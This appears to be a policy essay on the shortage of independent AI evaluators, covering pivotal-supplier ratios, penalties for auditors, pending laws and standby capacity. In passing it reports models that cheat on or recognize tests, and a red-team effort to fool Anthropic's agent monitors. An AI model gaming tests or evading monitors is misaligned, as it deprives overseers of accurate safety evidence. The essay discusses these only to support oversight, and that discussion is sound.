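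Electricity markets have the same problem, because a city may need power from nearby plants when transmission lines can't carry enough from elsewhere. According to the California ISO, the day-ahead market could have met demand in every hour of 2025 without its largest potentially pivotal supplier. But four local areas each had at least one pivotal supplier, meaning one they couldn't meet their needs without. In the Greater Bay area, independent suppliers had 5,899 megawatts to cover the 5,051 that utilities and other retailers needed to buy from them, a ratio of 1.17. Without the largest of those suppliers, the ratio was 0.49.

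Combining different services can also hide a shortage. In its first months, the California ISO analyzed standby capacity to raise output at short notice together with standby capacity to lower it. When it began buying the two separately in October 1998, it counted more hours with a pivotal supplier. It concluded that the combined figures had hidden part of the problem, because one service tended to be scarce when the other was plentiful. An authority that counted all AI testing together could make the same mistake.

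Irregular may be a bottleneck of this kind in cybersecurity, since it was testing models for four developers at once. But the developers may have had alternatives. The UK institute also runs cyberattack tests, though it is unclear how quickly it or a private evaluator could have replaced Irregular's exercises. An accreditation system could make such questions easier to answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it include endorsements for specialties such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, which would at least give an authority a list of the evaluators qualified in each.

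### Conflicts, clearance and starting time

Even a qualified evaluator may not be able to take over a particular job. Suppose the authority excludes D, which was using all four of its units for one developer. The other evaluators have six spare units, but four are at B, which helped this developer design its safeguards. B shouldn't judge those safeguards, so only two suitable units are available for four units of work. B could take over one of A's other clients, which would free A to test this developer's models. That would provide enough capacity in principle, but two evaluators would have to start with new clients instead of one.

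Security clearance narrows the choice further. Even a large evaluator cannot help with a test that uses classified information if it has no cleared staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest background checks on auditors before they see other sensitive material, and these checks could also delay a replacement.

The ratio also depends on how soon spare capacity can be used. Suppose half of the six spare units are ready at once, and the other half are ready after a month, once the evaluators supplying them have agreed on a contract, set up secure access and learned the developer's systems. In the first month after D's exclusion, the remaining evaluators can do 23 units, so the ratio is 0.96, and it reaches 1.08 only in the second month. Developers have often given evaluators only days to test a model, so a replacement that needs a month could easily miss the release, and the test should not count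 capacity that arrives after the deadline.

Evaluators may also have the capacity but not offer it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator could reasonably turn down the riskiest models if a lawsuit might cost far more than the fee. These are the models that most need outside testing. The California ISO had a similar problem because suppliers could own power plants and hold them back, so it counted the capacity they actually offered to the market.

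### Counting firms and market shares

A simpler test would be to count the evaluators or measure how evenly they share the market. The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal firms score 2,000. The five invented evaluators score 2,444 when their shares are measured by capacity.

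Neither number depends on how much testing the rules require. If the requirement rose from 24 units to 30, every evaluator would become pivotal, including the small evaluator E, whose ratio would be 28/30, but there would still be five evaluators and the concentration index would still be 2,444. Suppose instead that the requirement is 24 and the field has four evaluators that can each do ten units. The authority could exclude any one of them and still have 30 units left, a ratio of 1.25. Yet this field looks worse by both measures, because it has fewer firms and a higher concentration index, 2,500.

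A supplier can be pivotal even when its market share is too small for any rule of thumb about share to flag it. Sheffrin's figures for California's peak hour in 2002 show that the largest supplier had 4,424 of the 49,474 megawatts available, or about 9%. Demand was 48,070 megawatts, so the ratio of supply to demand without that supplier was 0.94.

The concentration index can also raise false alarms. When the California ISO compared the two measures for one of its services over six months, the concentration index was often high in hours when the other suppliers had plenty of capacity. Newbery (2008), in *Predicting market power in wholesale electricity markets*, also finds that the index gives implausible results for electricity unless economists adjust it for contracts. Market shares can't show whether the other evaluators could do the work of one that was removed, but they are still worth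 collecting because a large evaluator is more likely to be pivotal than a small one.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio works well for electricity because a megawatt from one power plant is much like a megawatt from another. AI tests aren't interchangeable. An evaluator might spend a week running a published benchmark or a week reading a model's chains of thought for signs of deception, and it is hard to say how many units each should count as. Counting staff hours would help a little, but an hour from one of the few people who can detect deception in chains of thought is worth far more than an hour from someone who can only run benchmarks.

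The amount of required testing is even harder to measure, because much of the demand is voluntary. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs of the break-ins, and apparently needed nobody's permission. The requirement can also shrink when an evaluator disappears, if the rule resembles the EU's code of practice, which makes allowances for developers that can't find a qualified assessor. The ratio might then never fall below 1, even though models were going untested.

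An authority could also raise the ratio by requiring less testing. If it made every test in the example a quarter shorter, the requirement would fall from 24 units to 18, and the ratio without A would rise from 0.83 to 1.11. The authority could then exclude A, but only because it had accepted weaker testing from everyone.

Quality may suffer well before capacity runs out. With D excluded, the remaining evaluators would have to work at 92% of their capacity every month, leaving little time to investigate a strange result or train new people. They might finish all the required tests but do many of them badly. If the authority wanted the safety margin that Sheffrin proposed for electricity, a ratio of 1.1, it could exclude only E. There is no evidence yet on the right margin for AI testing.

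The ratio is somewhat too pessimistic because it treats an excluded evaluator's capacity as lost, when its staff could work for competitors. If B hired half of A's people and could put them to work immediately, the ratio without A would be 1.04 instead of 0.83. Such hiring would make exclusion easier, but it could also let the people responsible for the bad work continue evaluating for a competitor.

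Even grid operators have to judge what to count. In its *Analysis of Structural System-Level*, the California ISO tried different assumptions about supply and demand and removed different numbers of suppliers. It argued for using the demand forecast that suppliers saw when they made their offers, rather than the demand that later occurred. Grid operators have meter readings to work from, but an authority calculating the ratio for real evaluators would first have to ask each one, in confidence, what it can test, for which developers and how soon it could start.

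## Who can penalize an AI evaluator today

AI evaluators in 2026 have most reason to fear losing the cooperation of the companies whose models they test. Public officials have much less power to penalize them. California passed a law in September that will let the state withdraw an evaluator's official designation, but the responsible agency has until 2028 to write the procedures. When Irregular's misconfigured hacking tests became public that summer, the state had no designation to withdraw, and any penalty for the mistake was largely up to the company's clients.

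### Developers

A developer can refuse to show an evaluator its next model, or hire a different evaluator, without explaining why. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, points out that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side." He thinks short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all follow from this.

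Developers can also punish an evaluator without dropping it. Testing periods were already short, and some testers told Axios in July 2026 that theirs were shrinking. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. A developer that resented an evaluator's last report could give it three days and a slow connection, and outsiders would assume this was the usual rush before a release. Axios reports no case of a developer doing this in revenge, and Chan is only one person, but an evaluator that depends on developers for time and access might soften a report even without a threat.

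Developers also suspend users who break their rules against misuse, and a researcher's test of whether a model will help with a crime looks much like a real attempt to get that help. According to Brundage and colleagues, some researchers fear suspension or legal action for tests done in good faith.

A developer's power to drop an evaluator partly serves the public. A developer should drop an evaluator that leaks the developer's secrets or leaves test machines connected to the internet. But it has less reason to drop one that works too quickly and finds nothing, which is the fault the public should worry about most. Some developers clearly do want to know about their models' dangers, and they will still prefer a thorough evaluator. But the public has to rely on them keeping that preference even when a bad result would delay a major release.

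Anthropic has proposed a law that would limit developers' control over what evaluators publish, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Developers would have to engage independent evaluators, who would keep confidential information secret but could publish nearly anything else, including criticism of how the developer behaved during the review. This would make pressure on evaluators more visible, but a developer could still choose a different evaluator next time.

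### Funders, customers and courts

A client's power to penalize an evaluator depends on how much of the evaluator's income it supplies. Brundage and colleagues write that in other fields, the usual threshold for a worrying share is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Suppose one evaluator worked for all six signatories of the White House accord, earned the same from each and had no other income. Each would supply 16.7%, above both thresholds. The evaluator would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%, and there may not be eleven frontier developers that want an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold. Accenture would stay below both thresholds, because its fees from any one AI developer are a tiny part of its revenue.

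A foundation that pays for evaluations has no model to sell, so it has less reason than a developer to punish bad news. It could end a grant over careless work, but only if it could tell that the work was careless. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies to pay for published assessments of audit quality, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Without such assessments, a funder probably has to judge evaluators by their reputation and publicity, and a careful report that finds no danger brings an evaluator little of either.

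Losing a funder could also do lasting damage, because good tests are becoming expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

Businesses that use AI models, and their insurers, have a motive to punish a bad evaluator because they would bear some of the cost of a bad evaluation. Brundage and colleagues expect pressure from them to serve as a stopgap until formal rules exist. But the developer is usually the evaluator's client, so a bank that distrusts an evaluator has to persuade the developer to hire a different one, which only a large customer could do. Governments are large customers, and they could insist on accredited auditors when they buy AI for health care or defense.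 An evaluator that lost its accreditation would then lose that work too. None of this pressure affects a developer like Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't put business customers first.

Courts could penalize an evaluator for bad work or for unwelcome findings, depending on who sues. Someone harmed by a model might sue the evaluator that vouched for it. A developer might sue over a report that hurt its sales or share price, and a small nonprofit evaluator could run out of money before winning the case. Brundage and colleagues propose a limited legal protection, or safe harbor, for auditors and researchers who work in good faith, follow best practices, disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. They warn against protecting auditors so broadly that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

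A draft federal bill takes a cruder approach. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, licensed auditors would be immune from claims of loss from an AI model they had audited. If the draft's wording matches the summary, this immunity appears to protect a careless auditor from lawsuits by people the model injures. It might not protect a careful auditor from a lawsuit by a developer angry about a critical report, since a fall in the developer's share price after the report is a loss from the report and not from the model.

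### State laws and federal bills

Several of these measures use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for an AI auditor designated or licensed by a government. The table gives the latest recorded action on each measure except Ohio's, for which it describes the bill as introduced.

| Measure | Status | Must developers hire an outside auditor? | Penalty for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
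| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | None |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026 | No | Loss of designation, under procedures due by January 1, 2028 |
| New York A11636 | Sent to committee July 29, 2026 | Yes, every year | Loss of accreditation, under rules due by July 1, 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in the 2025–2026 session | No | Loss of license on five grounds |
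| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Sent to committees July 23, 2026 | Yes, every year | Loss of license on at least six grounds |

Illinois's AI safety law makes audits compulsory but gives no one power to penalize the auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and the lead auditor to sign the report. But its fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to developers, so an auditor that ignored the standards would break the law without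 facing any penalty under it.

The state's attorney general might still act against a bad auditor indirectly. The law requires an auditor with "demonstrated competence," so the attorney general could argue that a developer who hired an incompetent one never had the required audit. Nobody has tested this argument, and the developer would pay the fine, but the threat might make developers choose auditors more carefully.

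California has done the reverse. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which tells the state's Government Operations Agency to write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The procedures must take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
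- inadequate documentation
- conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence of the IVO"
- lapses in cybersecurity

The same law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, so an evaluator that lost its designation could keep testing models for any developer that still wanted it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have let the state suspend or end the registration of any AI auditor, whereas the final law covers only those that seek the IVO title.

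The two laws might come to work together if developers with audits due in Illinois hire California IVOs as an easy way to show that their auditors are competent. An evaluator that lost its designation would then lose business. For now, neither state can face the dilemma that prosecutors may have faced with KPMG. California could remove an IVO without leaving any required audit undone, because it requires no audits, and Illinois has no power to remove an auditor.

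Under a New York bill, the State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a large developer could choose any verifier until the end of 2028, provided neither had a financial stake in the other. From January 1, 2029, it could hire only verifiers accredited by a state office. The office would have until July 1, 2028, to decide how to accredit verifiers and when it could revoke accreditation, so it might have only six months to build a list. If the list were short, revoking one accreditation could leave developers unable to comply with the law. The office would review its rules every year in light of changes in the verifier market, which would give it a chance to respond to a shortage.

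The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would leave verification voluntary but give developers a strong reason to seek it. If a licensed IVO had verified a model, courts would presume that the developer wasn't liable for injuries from the risks the IVO had checked. The bill says the attorney general "shall revoke" an IVO's license if its plan is misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence from the AI industry, if its methods become obsolete, or if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent. The attorney general could first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem if the public interest required it.

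The legal protection applies only if a licensed IVO had verified the model at the time of the injury. Revoking an IVO's license would therefore seem to leave all its clients without this protection until they found another IVO. They would have good reason to argue against the revocation, even though no law had required them to hire an IVO.

At the federal level, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license evaluators and let it revoke a license for serious failures of independence, obsolete methods or breaking the rules. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed at the development of AI models, which could well include the Illinois audit requirement. Its sponsors have since moved part of the plan into a separate bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced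 AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced that bill in July as a product of the same framework, and *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The under secretary would have to revoke a license on grounds similar to Ohio's, and also if the IVO failed to meet its obligations under the act. But if a model that an IVO had verified turned out to be too dangerous, the IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. Ohio's bill has no such exception, so an evaluator there could lose its license even after giving the right warning.

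The under secretary must revoke a license for obsolete methods, but only after finding that the methods are obsolete, which leaves room for leniency toward scarce firms. Evaluators often use similar tests, and a new generation of models could make all of those tests outdated in the same month. The under secretary would then have to revoke most of the licenses in the country or avoid making the finding, and with so few evaluators, avoiding it would be very tempting.

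### An auditor of auditors

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would be a nonprofit like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron. It would set minimum standards for AI auditors, subject to final government approval, and check whether auditors met them. It could fine auditors, revoke their accreditation, and refer serious cases to the authorities. It would also track how the market was developing, so the people deciding on a penalty could know who was available to take over the work.

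The hybrid form is meant to help the body hire qualified people. Anyone able to judge an evaluation of a frontier model could earn far more at a developer than in a government post, and a nonprofit could pay more than government does. To keep any one party from controlling the body, the plan would fund it from varied sources, let several governments appoint and remove board members, and give many of the board's seats to people from outside both AI development and auditing.

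Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, though they may not endorse all of it. It is encouraging that people who might have to answer to such a body helped propose it. However, established evaluators may also gain from rules that newcomers find hard to meet, so their support doesn't prove that the rules would be strict. Brundage and colleagues expect creating the body to take time because legislatures would have to act first.

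### Would more penalties silence evaluators?

One objection is that all of this addresses the wrong problem. The argument about firms that are too few to fail depends on evaluators being comfortable and hard to punish, while Chan describes people who can't risk annoying the companies they test. On this view, a new disciplinary body would give developers another way to put pressure on evaluators. A company unhappy with a report could file a complaint about the evaluator's conduct, and a small team might drop a true but awkward finding to avoid months of investigation. Others might not enter the field.

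This is largely right about 2026, but it concerns a developer's power to punish, while the argument about scarcity concerns an authority's. An evaluator can be vulnerable to its clients and still have little to fear from an authority. Scarcity doesn't protect it from developers today, because most outside testing is still voluntary. Compulsory audits would change that. In Illinois, a developer will have to hire an auditor and show it everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Dropping an auditor over a harsh report will be a serious inconvenience if only two are suitable, but a developer with ten to choose from can look for a more lenient one. New evaluators would therefore make it easier for an authority to remove a bad evaluator, but also for a developer to remove a good one.

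Whether public penalties would help or hurt an honest evaluator depends on how accurately the authority uses them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator finds something alarming. If it reports the finding, it has a 20% chance of losing the developer's business, worth $3 million, so reporting costs $600,000 on average. If it hides the finding and gets caught, it could lose an accreditation worth $10 million. With a 2% chance of getting caught, hiding costs $200,000 on average and is cheaper than reporting. If better inspections raise that chance to 10%, hiding costs $1 million on average and reporting becomes cheaper.

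Now suppose the developer can complain to the authority, and the authority wrongly revokes an honest evaluator's accreditation 5% of the time. Honesty then costs another $500,000, or $1.1 million in all, and hiding the finding is cheaper again. In general, an evaluator that cares only about money will report the finding if:

*(chance of losing accreditation for hiding it − chance of losing accreditation for reporting it) × value of accreditation > expected cost of the developer's retaliation*

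In this example, the difference between the two chances must be more than six percentage points. A harsher penalty helps only when the difference is positive. If the authority punished honest evaluators more often than dishonest ones, a harsher penalty would make silence more attractive. Most evaluators presumably care about more than money, but the effect should be in the same direction.

The authority therefore needs procedures that separate bad work from unwelcome findings. The simplest is to state the grounds for a penalty. California's list is useful because no ground on it mentions the result of an audit, and an agency can check for misrepresentation or missing records. Its ground about integrity, objectivity or competence is looser, and a developer could cite it against any evaluator whose report seemed hostile. Ohio's ground based on harm punishes an evaluator for bad luck as well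 as bad work. The FRONTIER Act's exception for problems that the IVO had already reported is better than either of these grounds because it gives an evaluator a reason to report problems in writing.

The people who decide the case also have to be independent of the developer that complained. Ohio's attorney general could delegate licensing decisions to an advisory council whose members couldn't work for AI companies or hold direct stakes in them. The council would have to record its deliberations on each revocation. The FRONTIER Act would have expert panels advise on revocations. Brundage and colleagues note that many specialists in frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, so neutral experts could be hard to find.

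It would also help to separate disputes about findings from complaints about conduct. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers get a chance to correct factual errors before a report is final, and that an arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes. If developers had to use that process before filing a complaint, an authority could dismiss complaints that repeated an argument they had already lost.

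An evaluator also needs a way to challenge the decision. California's law doesn't mention a hearing or an appeal, though the agency could include both in its procedures, and New York's bill leaves the whole process to later regulations. A fast ruling matters as much as the right to challenge, since a small evaluator might have to close while it waited.

The effect of penalties on newcomers is harder to predict. Legal risk and paperwork would surely deter some people. To reduce this, Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation gain experience in limited audit roles, such as technical analysis. Penalties might also attract some careful evaluators, who now compete with cheaper, shallower work that customers can't tell from their own.

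## Spare capacity, and what happens when there is none

An authority that suspends an evaluator halfway through a job needs another evaluator to finish it. The replacement will need trained people, computing power, secure facilities, legal agreements, access to the model and tests that work. Money can buy some of these within days, but others take months, and testing cannot resume until all of them are in place.

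### What a replacement needs

Computing power is probably the easiest kind of spare capacity to arrange. An evaluator can rent it, or a developer can let the evaluator run its models for free. METR, which accepts no money from AI companies, makes considerable use of such free access. A developer could give a replacement evaluator the same access in an afternoon.

Opening the model to a new evaluator is just as quick technically, but the two sides have to agree on terms first. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with the first four 65 days later, on November 16, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the agreements still fall short of the promise. OpenAI counts them toward its commitments under the White House accord, so at least one signatory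 now claims to have found its auditors. Contracts probably don't explain the whole 65 days, because OpenAI also had to choose the evaluators and decide what they would examine. A replacement might also save time by signing a copy of its predecessor's contract. Still, a developer that starts looking only after it loses an evaluator should expect to wait weeks.

Good security takes longer to build. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and run up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both attacks near misses and increased its spending on security. A newcomer would face the same attackers as soon as it began handling unreleased models.

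Qualified people are the hardest resource to find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that an audit team needs expertise matching the developer's team role for role. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice, published by the European Commission, suggests the experience required: a doctorate or equivalent research experience, having developed a recognized evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Nobody can acquire that experience during a suspension, so a replacement evaluator has to hire people who already have it. Many of them work for developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies consider their own employees well suited to evaluation, while some White House officials and AI executives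 think the existing evaluators are already too close to the companies.

A qualified team also needs tests, and tests become less useful over time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Axios reports that many frontier models now score highly on routine cybersecurity tests, and that the technology company Cisco built a benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. At the prices EquiStamp described, a benchmark with 20 unpublished software flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each flaw would lose its value once the software's maker repaired it. A replacement evaluator could buy last year's tests in a day, but would learn very little from them.

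### How much slack there is now

Evaluators in 2026 have little time to spare. Some now get days for work that used to get weeks, and Axios reports that rising computing costs and models that cheat or recognize tests slow them further. More evaluators wouldn't fix all of this, because part of the problem is limited access. Twice as many teams sharing the same connection for the same three days would get no more testing done.

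METR made a similar distinction before 2025. It said it couldn't promise to be available at short notice for thorough evaluations of all the leading developers, but that their reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than its own size.

Both conditions have since improved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said the organization was "investing heavily in hiring." METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that by June it had recruited researchers and given some of its contractors permanent jobs. Four developers had also taken part in its risk report by then. The work has grown as well. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the software the company uses to monitor its AI agents. This probably revealed more than any benchmark could, but it also took one of a few dozen people away from all other work. METR is now also one of OpenAI's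 four embedded evaluators, so suspending it would interrupt work at two developers.

### Why the market won't pay for idle evaluators

An evaluator that keeps people free for emergencies has to charge more than one that doesn't. If it employs 20 people and holds five in reserve, the other 15 have to earn all 20 salaries, so its fees must be a third higher. Its clients get the same report either way, so a cheaper competitor will take them.

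Developers would benefit from a reserve, but perhaps too little for any one of them to pay for it alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a standby team costs $6 million a year, that a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing its evaluator, and that the resulting delay would cost it $100 million. The team would save that developer an average of $2 million a year, less than the team costs. Six developers sharing the team could save up to $12 million a year between them, twice its cost, but each would prefer the other five to pay. They would save less if they all lost the same evaluator, because one team couldn't help six companies in the same month. These sums leave out the public's benefit from an authority that is able to punish bad work.

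A developer with more at stake might pay a standby evaluator a regular retainer. The evaluator could use it to finish slow preparations in advance: negotiating the contract, passing security checks and practicing on an older model. But it would then depend on a company it might later have to judge. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would bar evaluators from having other significant business with the developer or taking payment that depends on their findings. A retainer for evaluation alone could satisfy both conditions. The EU's rule is stricter: the glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires an outside evaluator to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A small evaluator that earned half its income from one retainer would probably fail that test, and METR's present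 policy wouldn't allow it to accept a retainer from a developer.

Retainers can also make spare capacity look larger than it is. One standby team could sell the same promise to six developers, as an insurer does, so an authority would have to count that team only once.

### Public money and Anthropic's proposals

A common fund could pay for a reserve without making an evaluator depend on one company. Under a framework for legislation that Anthropic (2026) published in June, money for evaluations would come from government or from a pool. Large developers would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. Government would set standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and support organizations that wanted to enter the field. Agencies could also rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random,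 so that a developer couldn't shop for a lenient one. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the framework, adds that governments and industry should ensure that evaluators get enough access to models.

Anthropic has an interest in this proposal. It needs evaluators for its own models, and public funding would cover part of the cost. The rules would also bind its largest rivals, because they would cover any developer that trains sufficiently large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. But the proposal isn't simply self-serving, because it would also expose Anthropic to penalties, including for giving an evaluator too little time or access.

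Requiring "at least one" evaluator would not create spare capacity, because a developer could comply with a single evaluator and nobody would have to keep another in reserve. Funding new evaluators doesn't create a reserve either, because they will fill their time with paying work like everyone else. The fund would have to pay some of them specifically to stay available.

Donors could do this today. They already provide most of METR's income, and the EU's AI Office adds a small contract for technical assistance. But it may be difficult to persuade a donor that the best use of scarce experts is to keep them on standby.

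### Stretching the people there are

Shared software costs much less than idle staff. METR has released Hawk, its system for running evaluations on a large scale, for others to use, including at least one government unit. A replacement evaluator whose staff already knew Hawk could start sooner than one whose staff had to learn its predecessor's private system.

Records are harder to pass on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, explaining that it could help competing developers. A successor would need the private file to continue METR's work. The AI Office might be able to keep such a file safe, since the EU code's glossary suggests that developers can show that a test is reproducible by securely giving the office its data, code and documentation.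 If the office could then lend these to a replacement, the replacement might save weeks. But it would have to decide how far to trust records made by an evaluator that had just lost its accreditation, and might have to redo the tests.

New entrants would add more capacity in the long run. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients. While the EU was still drafting its code, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argued that compulsory testing could attract others, and called for the EU to add grants, competitions and accreditation. The paper is probably right that few people will build a company around work that developers can cancel at will. But compulsory testing would increase demand immediately, while new evaluators need time to become competent, so the shortage could get worse before it gets better.

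Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certification for auditors and would let firms that lack some of the expertise use subcontractors or form consortia. This would help a newcomer take on its first large job, but it also makes it easy to count the same expert twice. If two consortia list the same biologist and one consortium is removed, the other may still have its expert, but the biologist can't do both jobs.

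Automation could free up existing staff. Suppose an evaluation takes 60 days of staff time, 40 of them on routine work. Automating nine-tenths of the routine work would cut the total to 24 days, so the same people could do two and a half times as many evaluations. The gain would be much smaller for an investigation of whether a model is deceiving its testers, which may involve little routine work.

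### Who bears the cost when nobody can take over

If no private evaluator is available, the authority has to decide who will bear the cost.

| Response | Who bears most of the cost | Does it give developers a reason to prepare? |
|---|---|---|
| Waive the test | The public, which gets a model that no outsider has tested | No |
| Allow release and extend the deadline | The public, until someone does the test | A little |
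| Halt release until someone does the test | The developer and its customers | Yes, if the developer expects the halt to last |
| Call in government testers | Taxpayers, unless the developer pays | Only if the developer pays |

Government testers can help only if they are trained and available, so that choice also depends on someone having paid for a reserve.

The EU's code comes close to a waiver for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. It requires developers to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, as well as run their own tests. Appendix 3.5 exempts a model that is similar to, or no more dangerous than, one whose risks are already acceptable. It also exempts developers that "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators, despite using early search efforts." The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business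 days, and the developer must also promptly notify any evaluators it has identified. If the search fails, the developer can rely on its own tests, but it must consider the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Some exemption of this kind is reasonable while evaluators are scarce. Soder and Oueslati, who strongly favored compulsory assessment, recommended allowing one after a four-week search. But the final version doesn't distinguish a field with no qualified evaluators from one in which they all rejected the developer's terms. The code limits abuse of this gap by requiring developers to give evaluators adequate time, access and resources, and it treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. A developer that offered three days and found no willing evaluator would therefore have a poor excuse. The European Commission has been able to challenge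 such excuses since August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to request information and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The exemption suits a developer that never found an evaluator better than it suits a developer that has just lost its evaluator. A 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing takes eight weeks, even without negotiation. If an authority suspended an evaluator two weeks before a release, the developer could truthfully say that it had searched early and that no replacement was available in time. It would probably claim the exemption and release the model on schedule. The authority could punish the evaluator without resistance, but only because the public would go without the test.

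This could become common. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected its rules to cover only 5 to 15 developers, but they warned that the law's computing threshold might capture hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

### How the SEC handled Andersen's clients

In 2002, American regulators let some of Arthur Andersen's clients file their audited accounts late. The SEC's *Requirements for Arthur Andersen LLP Auditing Clients* (2002) took effect on March 18, four days after the firm was indicted. Companies still had to file accounts on time, but if Andersen couldn't finish a company's audit, or the company no longer wanted it to, the company could file unaudited accounts and generally had 60 days to replace them with audited ones. It remained just as liable for what it filed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2002) noted that companies also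 had to explain any material differences between the two versions. The temporary rules expired at the end of the year.

Companies could also keep Andersen as their auditor if they filed a letter reporting its assurances about its quality controls and about keeping enough of the same people on the audit. An AI authority could set a similar condition for letting a suspended evaluator finish work that nobody else could take over.

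The SEC's approach worked partly because four other large firms could take on most of the audits. An extension helps when a replacement exists but isn't ready. If there is no replacement, the same problem returns 60 days later. If unaudited accounts mislead investors during an extension, a court can order compensation afterward, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do irreversible damage in that time.

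The SEC's treatment of new registrants would suit AI better. It gave no extension to companies that were registering securities but didn't yet have to file regular reports, so they needed audited accounts from the start, whatever had happened to their auditor. An AI authority could likewise accept a late test for a minor update to a model that outsiders had already examined, and refuse one for a much more capable model.

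### Would a halt make developers prepare?

Anthropic's framework is closer to a halt. An agency could stop a developer from deploying further models until it had the required evaluation, and the framework has no exemption for developers that can't find an evaluator. But the agency could settle for a fine instead. Even if it halted release, the developer could go on using the model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise during internal use, long before release.

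The case for a halt is that the developer loses money if it is unprepared. In the earlier example, a standby team cost $6 million a year and saved the developer only $2 million. With a waiver, the team would save it nothing. If the developer instead faced a halt that cost $400 million, the team would save it an average of $8 million a year, so the developer would have reason to hire the team without public money.

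But the developer could also wait and ask for leniency if the worst happened. A standby team costs money every year, whereas the developer needs to lobby only in the rare year when it loses its evaluator. The team is therefore worth hiring only if:

*chance of losing the evaluator × cost of the halt × (1 − chance of leniency) > cost of the standby team*

With these numbers, a 25% chance of leniency reduces the expected saving from $8 million to $6 million, and the team no longer pays for itself. The threat of a halt works only if developers think the authority would carry it out.

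The Andersen case gives some reason for doubt, since relief came within four days. The SEC said it wanted to keep information flowing to investors, and we needn't assume companies pressured it. A developer could still reasonably conclude that an authority will make exceptions when an evaluator's collapse threatens many companies at once. The developer could ask the authority to spare the evaluator or to waive the test. A waiver is probably the easier request, because the developer wouldn't have to defend bad work.

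This problem is worse when developers share an evaluator. If one developer has to stop while its rivals continue, it loses customers to them and gets little sympathy from them. If all of them relied on the same evaluator, they would stop together, lose fewer customers to one another and ask for relief together.

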